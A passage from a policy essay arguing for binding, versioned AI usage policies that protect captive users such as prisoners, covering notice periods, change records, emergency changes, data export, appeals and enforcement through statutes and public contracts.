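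If staff stopped one of Nova's answers, *Martinez* would be more useful. Its safeguards include notice to the prisoner the message was meant for, whereas Missouri's guide for families mentions notice only to the sender. Nova can't protest the rejection, but Jones's company could. For the safeguards to apply, a court would have to accept that they cover e-messages, and perhaps also messages written by software.

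The prisoner has almost no direct claim against the model provider if it restricts the model. The provider's contract is with Beyond Bars AI and probably allows the provider to change the model. Beyond Bars AI could have obligations to its users, depending on what it has promised them. If it kept advertising help with legal work after Nova stopped providing it, the FTC or Missouri's attorney general could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

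Missouri's consumer law also lets people sue over deceptive sales, but only if they bought something and lost money. A relative who paid $250 for a year's sponsorship because of that advertisement might have a case, but the prisoner who needed the legal help and had ten free minutes a month probably would not.

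## What a binding, versioned usage policy would contain, and the case against it

A prisoner who uses Nova has almost no legal right to a warning when the model behind it changes. A binding usage policy could create that right. Most of its parts already exist in a European code of practice, draft federal contract terms or the habits of the larger AI companies, but no provider seems to have combined them for people who can't leave.

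### A numbered text and a public archive

The provider would number and date every version of its usage policy, keep the old versions online and mark what changed in each. Under its older terms, Securus could overwrite its web page and leave customers unable to prove what it had promised. Anthropic's archive and OpenAI's change log largely prevent that, though readers still have to find the changed words themselves.

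Large providers have agreed to do more for another document, the safety framework, which sets out how they manage the gravest risks from their most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI that requires this framework. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Companies that sign this part must keep a framework and give each update a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the framework has changed. A company that does this for a long technical document could do it for a usage policy of a few pages.

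A numbered text would still not show changes in what the model itself refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for such changes from outside. The researchers collected 3,121 passages on 421 social issues, mostly research topics from the Pew Research Center. The passages came from Wikipedia, whose articles are fairly neutral in tone. In biweekly runs, the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the passages and records the refusals.

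Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who distributes it by mail. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues treat these findings as leads for further investigation, which seems right. An average category has only about 60 passages, so a few refusals can move its rate, and few people use a chatbot to recite encyclopedia articles, as the test does. But a provider could run a better test on its own model before each release and list in the change record the subjects where refusals rose or fell sharply.

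The record should also cover routing between models. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed contract terms titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. These would require contractors to disclose routing decisions and the reasons for them. ChatGPT's users had no such record when a different model began answering their messages in September 2025.

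No provider could issue a notice for every small adjustment, so the policy has to define which changes require one. The revised draft that GSA published for comment in June would make contractors report planned "material" changes (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). ACT (2026), a technology trade association, objected to that standard as too absolute. A usage policy could define a change as material by its effect on users, if it removed a function, raised a price, or made the model usually refuse a kind of request it used to answer, or answer a kind it used to refuse.

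Most people will never read a usage policy, however long its archive, but a few readers can act for many. Open Terms Archive, a free-software project, downloads companies' terms several times a day and saves every version. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) used these records and found that large technology companies had increased their collection of data for AI training during 2025. Open Terms Archive's *Impact on consumer protection* reports a smaller success, in which the project's users got companies to fix several broken links to cancellation forms. In prison, the reader might be a jailhouse lawyer, who would need a printed copy.

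### Reasons, and what a provider can keep secret

The provider would state what prompted each change, what kind of evidence it had, and what would lead it to lift the restriction. A federal prison gave "safety and security" as its reason for disabling tablet functions. Nobody can check a reason that general or tell when it no longer applies. If a provider said that its model had invented quotations in pupils' history essays, a teacher could test whether the problem was real and whether the restriction had fixed it.

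Providers can object that such detail helps people get around the rules. The usual reply is that a company can publish the rule and the fact that it changed, while withholding how it detects breaches. California's law on frontier models already allows a similar compromise for safety documents. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Similarly, a provider could announce that it had changed how it detects requests for malicious software and leave out the signals it looks for.

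This reply is convincing when the change is a new refusal. People who want to misuse a model test it constantly, so they will find the refusal whether or not the provider announces it. Dai and colleagues found unannounced changes using nothing more specialised than Wikipedia. Secrecy therefore does more to confuse honest users than to prevent misuse.

The argument for notice is less convincing for silent monitoring. A company may watch for a pattern of suspicious requests and gather evidence without blocking anything, and announcing this could warn the people it was about to identify. However, such monitoring doesn't limit what anyone can do with the model. It raises privacy questions, but a duty to disclose restrictions could exclude it until the company refused a request or closed an account.

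Very specific rules are even harder to publish. If a provider prohibited questions about one step in making a toxin, readers would learn from the published rule which step mattered. The provider could publish a broader category and give the exact rule to a regulator in confidence. A chemistry student might then be unable to tell whether the policy prohibited an ordinary question, but that seems acceptable for a small number of rules.

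### Notice that grows with the cost of leaving

The women suing in Tennessee say that staff collected their tablets 20 days after the department announced the replacement. A binding policy would set a minimum notice period, with more notice where users find it harder to leave. Existing laws and company promises mostly set notice periods of 15 to 60 days. A reasonable scale might be 15 days for subscribers who can cancel, 30 for a school or clinic, and 60 for a prison or benefits agency. These figures are a matter of judgement, but 60 days isn't excessive for a prisoner, who may need two weeks just to exchange letters with a relative.

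A provider often can't tell which of its users are captive, so the deployer would have to declare the setting when it bought access. Describing a prison service as an ordinary app would breach the deployer's contract.

Notice is useful mainly because it gives people time to act. Do and colleagues found no clear sign that it softens people's immediate reactions, but it can let someone finish a legal draft, print photographs or find another source of help. If users can do none of these things, extending the notice period from 30 days to 60 will achieve very little.

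For the largest changes, users need a period when both versions work. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide a successor model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. This overlap lets people try the new model on real work while they can still go back. Running both models costs the provider more than sending a message, so an overlap makes most sense when a company retires a model.

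Advance notice of a rule change also reaches people who want to misuse the system, and they can do so before the change takes effect. The harm depends on what they could do in that time. If a school chatbot will stop writing essay outlines next month, a rush of requests for outlines does little damage. But a month's warning that a provider will block a working method for producing malicious software could harm thousands of people, so the provider should treat that case as an emergency. Most serious misuse already breaks the current policy, and a provider doesn't need a notice period to enforce an existing rule.

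### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a usage policy harms people who relied on what the provider has removed. Loosening it can harm people who relied on the restriction, many of whom may never use the product. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy, for example, prohibited using Claude to identify content for a government organisation to censor. If a provider dropped a rule like that, a prison could start screening letters with the provider's model. The prisoners, who would not be users of the model, might notice only that more of their letters did not arrive.

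A usage policy should therefore require notice when rules loosen as well as when they tighten. GSA's draft covers both, with different notice periods. According to Letson and colleagues, a contractor would have to give 30 days' notice before planned material changes, and seven days' notice upon identifying a change that weakened the model's safeguards. The seven-day rule suits a weakness that the contractor discovers after an update, but a provider that plans to remove a protection can give notice beforehand.

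Many relaxations of the rules hurt nobody. A provider that finds its filter blocking ordinary questions about diabetes should fix the filter right away and record the change afterwards. Only a relaxation that removes a protection for other people would need the full notice period.

Same-day relaxations also partly address the worry that fixed rules will lock in bad restrictions. Under a versioned policy, the provider can still change any rule by following a fixed procedure. But if restoring a restriction takes 60 days, a cautious provider may never risk lifting it. The policy could therefore allow trials, in which the provider announces that it is relaxing a rule until a stated date and can restore the rule before then without fresh notice. Users would know not to rely on the relaxed rule for anything important until the provider confirmed it.

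A provider could also avoid the procedure by writing a rule so vague that it never needs changing. California's catch-all ban on threats to a prison's legitimate interests comes close. Regular tests of the model would expose some hidden changes in how the provider applies such a rule, because refusals would rise while the wording stayed the same. The tests would not reveal that the provider had started closing accounts for conduct it used to tolerate. Outsiders would need figures on account closures, broken down by rule, to see that.

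### Emergency changes that expire

Some dangerous behaviour needs a fix the same day, so the policy should let a provider make an emergency change without the ordinary notice if waiting would probably cause serious harm. The provider would have to announce the change within 72 hours and give its reasons within two weeks. The exemption from ordinary notice would expire after 30 days unless a named senior employee confirmed in writing that the danger remained.

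The expiry date is needed because temporary restrictions tend to outlast their causes. Staff move on, nobody reviews the filter, and users conclude that the model was always like this. A provider with a real reason to keep a restriction can easily confirm it, since confirmation takes only a paragraph.

If restrictions expired automatically, an employee who missed a deadline could cause a filter against weapons requests to shut off. The expiry would therefore end the provider's legal permission for the restriction but leave the software running. A provider that missed the deadline would have to confirm the restriction late, start the ordinary procedure or remove it, and could face a penalty for the delay.

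Providers might also label too many changes as emergencies. The European safety chapter proposes immediate updates to the code itself, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". A usage policy could copy that limit, and the provider could publish how many emergency changes it made each year and how many it later withdrew. If a company declared 40 emergencies and withdrew none of the changes, a regulator would have good reason to review them.

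After an emergency or unplanned change, GSA would also require a contractor to describe any way of repairing or reversing it. This is useful because people who lose a function need to know whether it is likely to return soon, so they can decide whether to wait or look for help elsewhere.

### Getting the notice to the user

Providers say, with some justification, that they cannot see end users. Anthropic or OpenAI may know only that a company sends it requests, and making the provider collect prisoners' names to warn them of rule changes would do prisoners more harm than good. A pass-through duty avoids this by requiring the provider to tell the deployer, which then has a few days to tell its users.

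GSA has drafted the most detailed version of such a chain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes its four roles. One company develops the model, another may host it, a third adapts it for a particular purpose and a fourth delivers the finished product. Each would have its own duties, and a company that filled several roles would have the duties of all of them.

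Sellers dislike being held responsible for one another. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, told GSA that its members "can only be responsible for matters within their control" and generally can't compel a provider to disclose a model's intermediate steps. This is a fair objection to making a small deployer guarantee a large provider's conduct, and it suggests dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. A deployer would be responsible for forwarding the notices it received and announcing its own changes, but not for changes the provider concealed.

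PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called GSA's flow-down obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer may not know who is running its model. But it also can't alter a copy on someone else's computer, so the deployer controls the changes and should have to announce them.

GSA's chain has a large gap here because its notices go to the contracting officer, the official who manages the purchase, which protects the buyer. A prison department could receive a notice without passing it on to users. Eiger and colleagues describe the same gap between customer and user in prison technology.

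The notice therefore has to reach people in a form they can use without the internet. On a tablet, it could appear before the chatbot opens and stay available afterwards. A phone service could read it aloud without deducting the time from the caller's free minutes. Staff could also post a printed copy in each housing unit and put one in the law library, as California's prisons had to do with the proposed tablet regulation. To limit the deployer's work, the provider could supply a plain half-page summary and a Spanish translation, so that the deployer would only need to add local details.

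### Taking data out, and appealing

Prisoners lost photographs and messages when departments changed vendors. Chatbot users could similarly lose saved conversations, drafts and notes. A binding policy would let them export these for free before a change cut off access.

GSA's March draft would require contractors to let government customers export conversation histories, uploaded documents and media files in an open format, complete enough for another system to reconstruct them. That would suit an agency with its own technical staff, but a prisoner can't do much with a data file and needs either a transfer to the next tablet or a printout. The department might reasonably screen the material first, though it has usually had a chance to read the messages already.

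A binding policy would let users appeal a closed account or a wrongly applied restriction. Someone other than the original decision-maker would review the appeal, and the user would get an answer and a reason by a fixed date. This would help people like the former prisoner in Washington who could not challenge the loss of contact with family. Users would also have to be able to appeal on paper, in case their tablet has stopped working. In its final tablet memo, the Idaho Department of Correction told people to report tablet problems on the new tablets or on a paper form.

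Appeals could become very expensive if users could contest every refusal by a popular chatbot, since a provider might answer millions of requests a day. A person who gets one odd refusal can usually rephrase the question. The right to appeal could therefore cover all account closures, but single refusals only when the user is captive and the refusal affects something important, such as a benefit, a medical request or a court deadline.

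Companies value this kind of protection for themselves. After contractors objected to GSA's first draft, the revision gave them several safeguards. According to Crowell & Moring, the government must give a contractor specific written notice, explain the basis for its decision and allow time to fix the problem before the contractor has to pay certain costs of shutting down a system that breaks GSA's neutrality rules. Notice, an explanation and time to fix the problem could also help a prisoner whose account is closed.

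### A sample change record

The following record is invented, including the chatbot Tern, the companies, the dates and the test results. It shows how a provider and a deployer could fit the main parts of the policy on one printed sheet.

| Invented record | Tern, a chatbot on prison tablets |
|---|---|
| Change number | 14. It replaces part of version 13, which you can read on the tablet or in the law library. |
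| Posted | 1 March 2027 |
| Takes effect | 30 April 2027 (60 days' notice) |
| Who decided | Corrow Models, which makes the AI model. Fennick Learning, which runs Tern, is passing this notice on. |
| Old rule | "Tern can translate letters and documents." |
| New rule | "Tern can translate letters and documents, **except court papers**." |
| Type of change | Tighter |
| Reason | We checked 200 translated court papers. In 14 of them, Tern got a date or an amount of money wrong. |
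| What we have left out | How Tern recognises a court paper, because people could use this to disguise one. |
| Until 30 April | Tern will still translate court papers, with a warning to check every date and amount against the original. |
| What you can do now | Save or print your past translations free of charge. Ask the law library for the list of court interpreters. |
| When we will review it | 1 September 2027. We will lift the rule if errors fall below 1 in 200. |
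| If Tern refuses the wrong document | Use the "Appeal" button or paper form T-2. A person will reply within 10 days. |

The 7% error rate in this example is high enough to justify a restriction, and perhaps to justify acting at once. The provider compromises by adding a warning to each translation immediately, then giving the full notice period before the restriction takes effect. If the same checks had found Tern turning "you must appear" into "you need not appear", an emergency change would be easier to defend. The provider would then post a record showing that the restriction took effect the day it was posted and would lapse on a set date unless somebody confirmed it.

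The line about withheld details is the weakest in the record. A prisoner would gain little by disguising a court paper to get a bad translation, so a reader might suspect that the company is withholding details out of habit. But if the company has to give a reason for each omission, readers can at least see when the reason is poor.

### Four ways to bind a provider

A provider can adopt all of this tomorrow and abandon it next month. The policy is binding only if someone can enforce it, and there are four main ways to arrange that.

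| Method | Who could enforce it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator or attorney general, and users if the law lets them sue | Covers companies that would never volunteer | Slow to pass, and officials may neglect it |
| Contract terms | The deployer, and users if the contract gives them rights | Can fit one service closely | Small deployers can't negotiate |
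| Conditions set by public purchasers | The department, school or agency that pays | Reaches many captive users directly | The purchaser may have no wish to protect them |
| Voluntary commitment with outside tracking | Mostly customers and the press | Quick and cheap | The company can withdraw |

A statute is the only one of these that covers a provider regardless of who its customers are. But Europe's platform-to-business regulation shows that a statute can do little if nobody uses it. Arthur Cox (2024), a law firm, reports that a European Commission evaluation found poor compliance by platforms and low awareness among the businesses they served. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the regulation as dormant for most of its six years. Then in November 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms, and in January 2026 Booking amended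 its own by a French regulator's deadline.

The size of the penalty also matters. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For the large developers with the heaviest duties, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company might still comply to protect its reputation, but a fine that small would seldom determine whether it does.

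Contract terms are easier to start with. A deployer could ask its provider for 60 days' notice of changes and the right to forward each notice to users. A large school system might have the bargaining power to get such a promise, but a company the size of Beyond Bars AI would probably have to accept the standard terms. Even a good contract may give users no rights of their own unless it states that they can enforce it.

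Public purchasers have more leverage, and they buy many of the services that people can't avoid. Tennessee's tablet contract came through a master agreement that serves many states, so one clause in such an agreement could protect prisoners in other states too. GSA's draft clause shows that a government buyer will ask for advance notice, data export and duties along the supply chain when its own interests are at stake. GSA's Federal Register notice describes the clause as a draft for comment before any further action, so it is better evidence of what purchasers want than of what providers will accept.

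Purchasers can also use this power to weaken a usage policy. Both of GSA's drafts would stop a model from refusing government requests because of the company's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the March draft to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow its model for "all lawful purposes". After that dispute, federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. A corrections department with the same clause could override a provider's rule against using its model to censor messages, and the department's bargaining power would then leave prisoners worse off.

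A second problem with relying on the department is that it would be enforcing a duty to give notice to people whose complaints it already finds inconvenient, and it would have imposed some of the restrictions itself. A state legislature could require the clause in every prison contract and let an independent inspector or ombudsman enforce it.

Voluntary commitments work best when outsiders can check them. Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection covers 56 documents from 12 services. Since November 2025, a server in Bremen has downloaded each document twice a day, so the archive would normally catch a silent edit within about 12 hours. According to Open Terms Archive's *Impact on compliance*, the European Commission used the archive's software for a large study of the platform-to-business regulation in 2022 and launched its own database of companies' terms in December 2023.

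But such tracking is fragile. An Open Terms Archive collection that began as a university project in 2023 covered 141 documents from 48 AI services. Volunteers took over the collection when the project ended, and updates stopped on 1 December 2025. The newer collection follows the terms for the European Union, which may differ from those shown to Americans. Such trackers cannot cover private contracts or detect new filters, so someone would also have to keep testing the models, as Dai and colleagues did.

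A voluntary commitment has some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission may bring a deception action against a company that breaks a public promise. Such an action does not apply to a company that never makes the promise. Meta, for instance, had not signed the European code by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

For captive users, public contracts seem the best place to start, because the contract that locks users into a provider can also include terms that protect them. A short statute could then require every large provider to number, date and archive its usage policy, which would be cheap and help everybody. Outside trackers would make both the contract terms and the statute easier to enforce. Public contracts would not cover a private clinic's patients or a companion app's users, who would still depend on the statute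 and on whatever the company had promised.

### Dividing the duty

The provider and the deployer have to share the work. The provider knows why it changed the model, and only it can archive its own policy, while the deployer knows who the users are, what language they read and whether they have a court date soon. Each should therefore announce and explain the restrictions it imposes. The deployer should also forward the provider's notices and handle the first stage of an appeal.

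If a refusal came from the provider's model, the deployer would need help explaining it. The European code has a modest precedent in a rule that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must normally answer within 14 days when a company building on their model needs more information about its capabilities and limits. A similar deadline would let a deployer find out whether a change by the provider or the deployer's own instructions caused the refusal.

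In a prison, the corrections department would also need to give notice of changes. Otherwise a provider could give 60 days' notice of a small change to the chatbot's legal answers, and a warden could remove the chatbot the same day without telling anyone. If the department had a real security problem, it could use the same emergency rule as the provider.

### Whether providers would refuse to serve captive users

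The most worrying objection is that these requirements could leave captive users with no service. Prisons and small clinics bring in little money compared with large businesses, and they attract bad publicity. A provider facing longer notice periods, appeals and possible fines might change its usage policy to forbid prisons and clinics from using the model, and it could do so while giving all the required notice.

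Nobody has measured how likely this is. Large providers already do much of the work, and Anthropic's 30-day notice period for schools suggests a company will accept some extra duties to reach a market it wants. But prisons may be less attractive. PSC asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens even on federal contracts, which are worth far more than a chatbot for one state's prisons.

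Several design choices would reduce the burden. If the numbered archive were required for all users, companies would have less reason to avoid serving captive ones. Regulators could publish a template for the change record so that a deployer with three employees wouldn't need a lawyer to write one. The law could also protect a company that made an honest mistake about whether a change was material and promptly corrected the record.

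Some providers might leave anyway. For a prisoner working on a court appeal, losing the chatbot could be worse than using one whose rules change without warning. A legislature could limit that risk by first requiring only the cheapest parts, the numbered text and the forwarded notice. After a year or two, it could add longer notice periods and appeals if providers were still willing to serve prisons.
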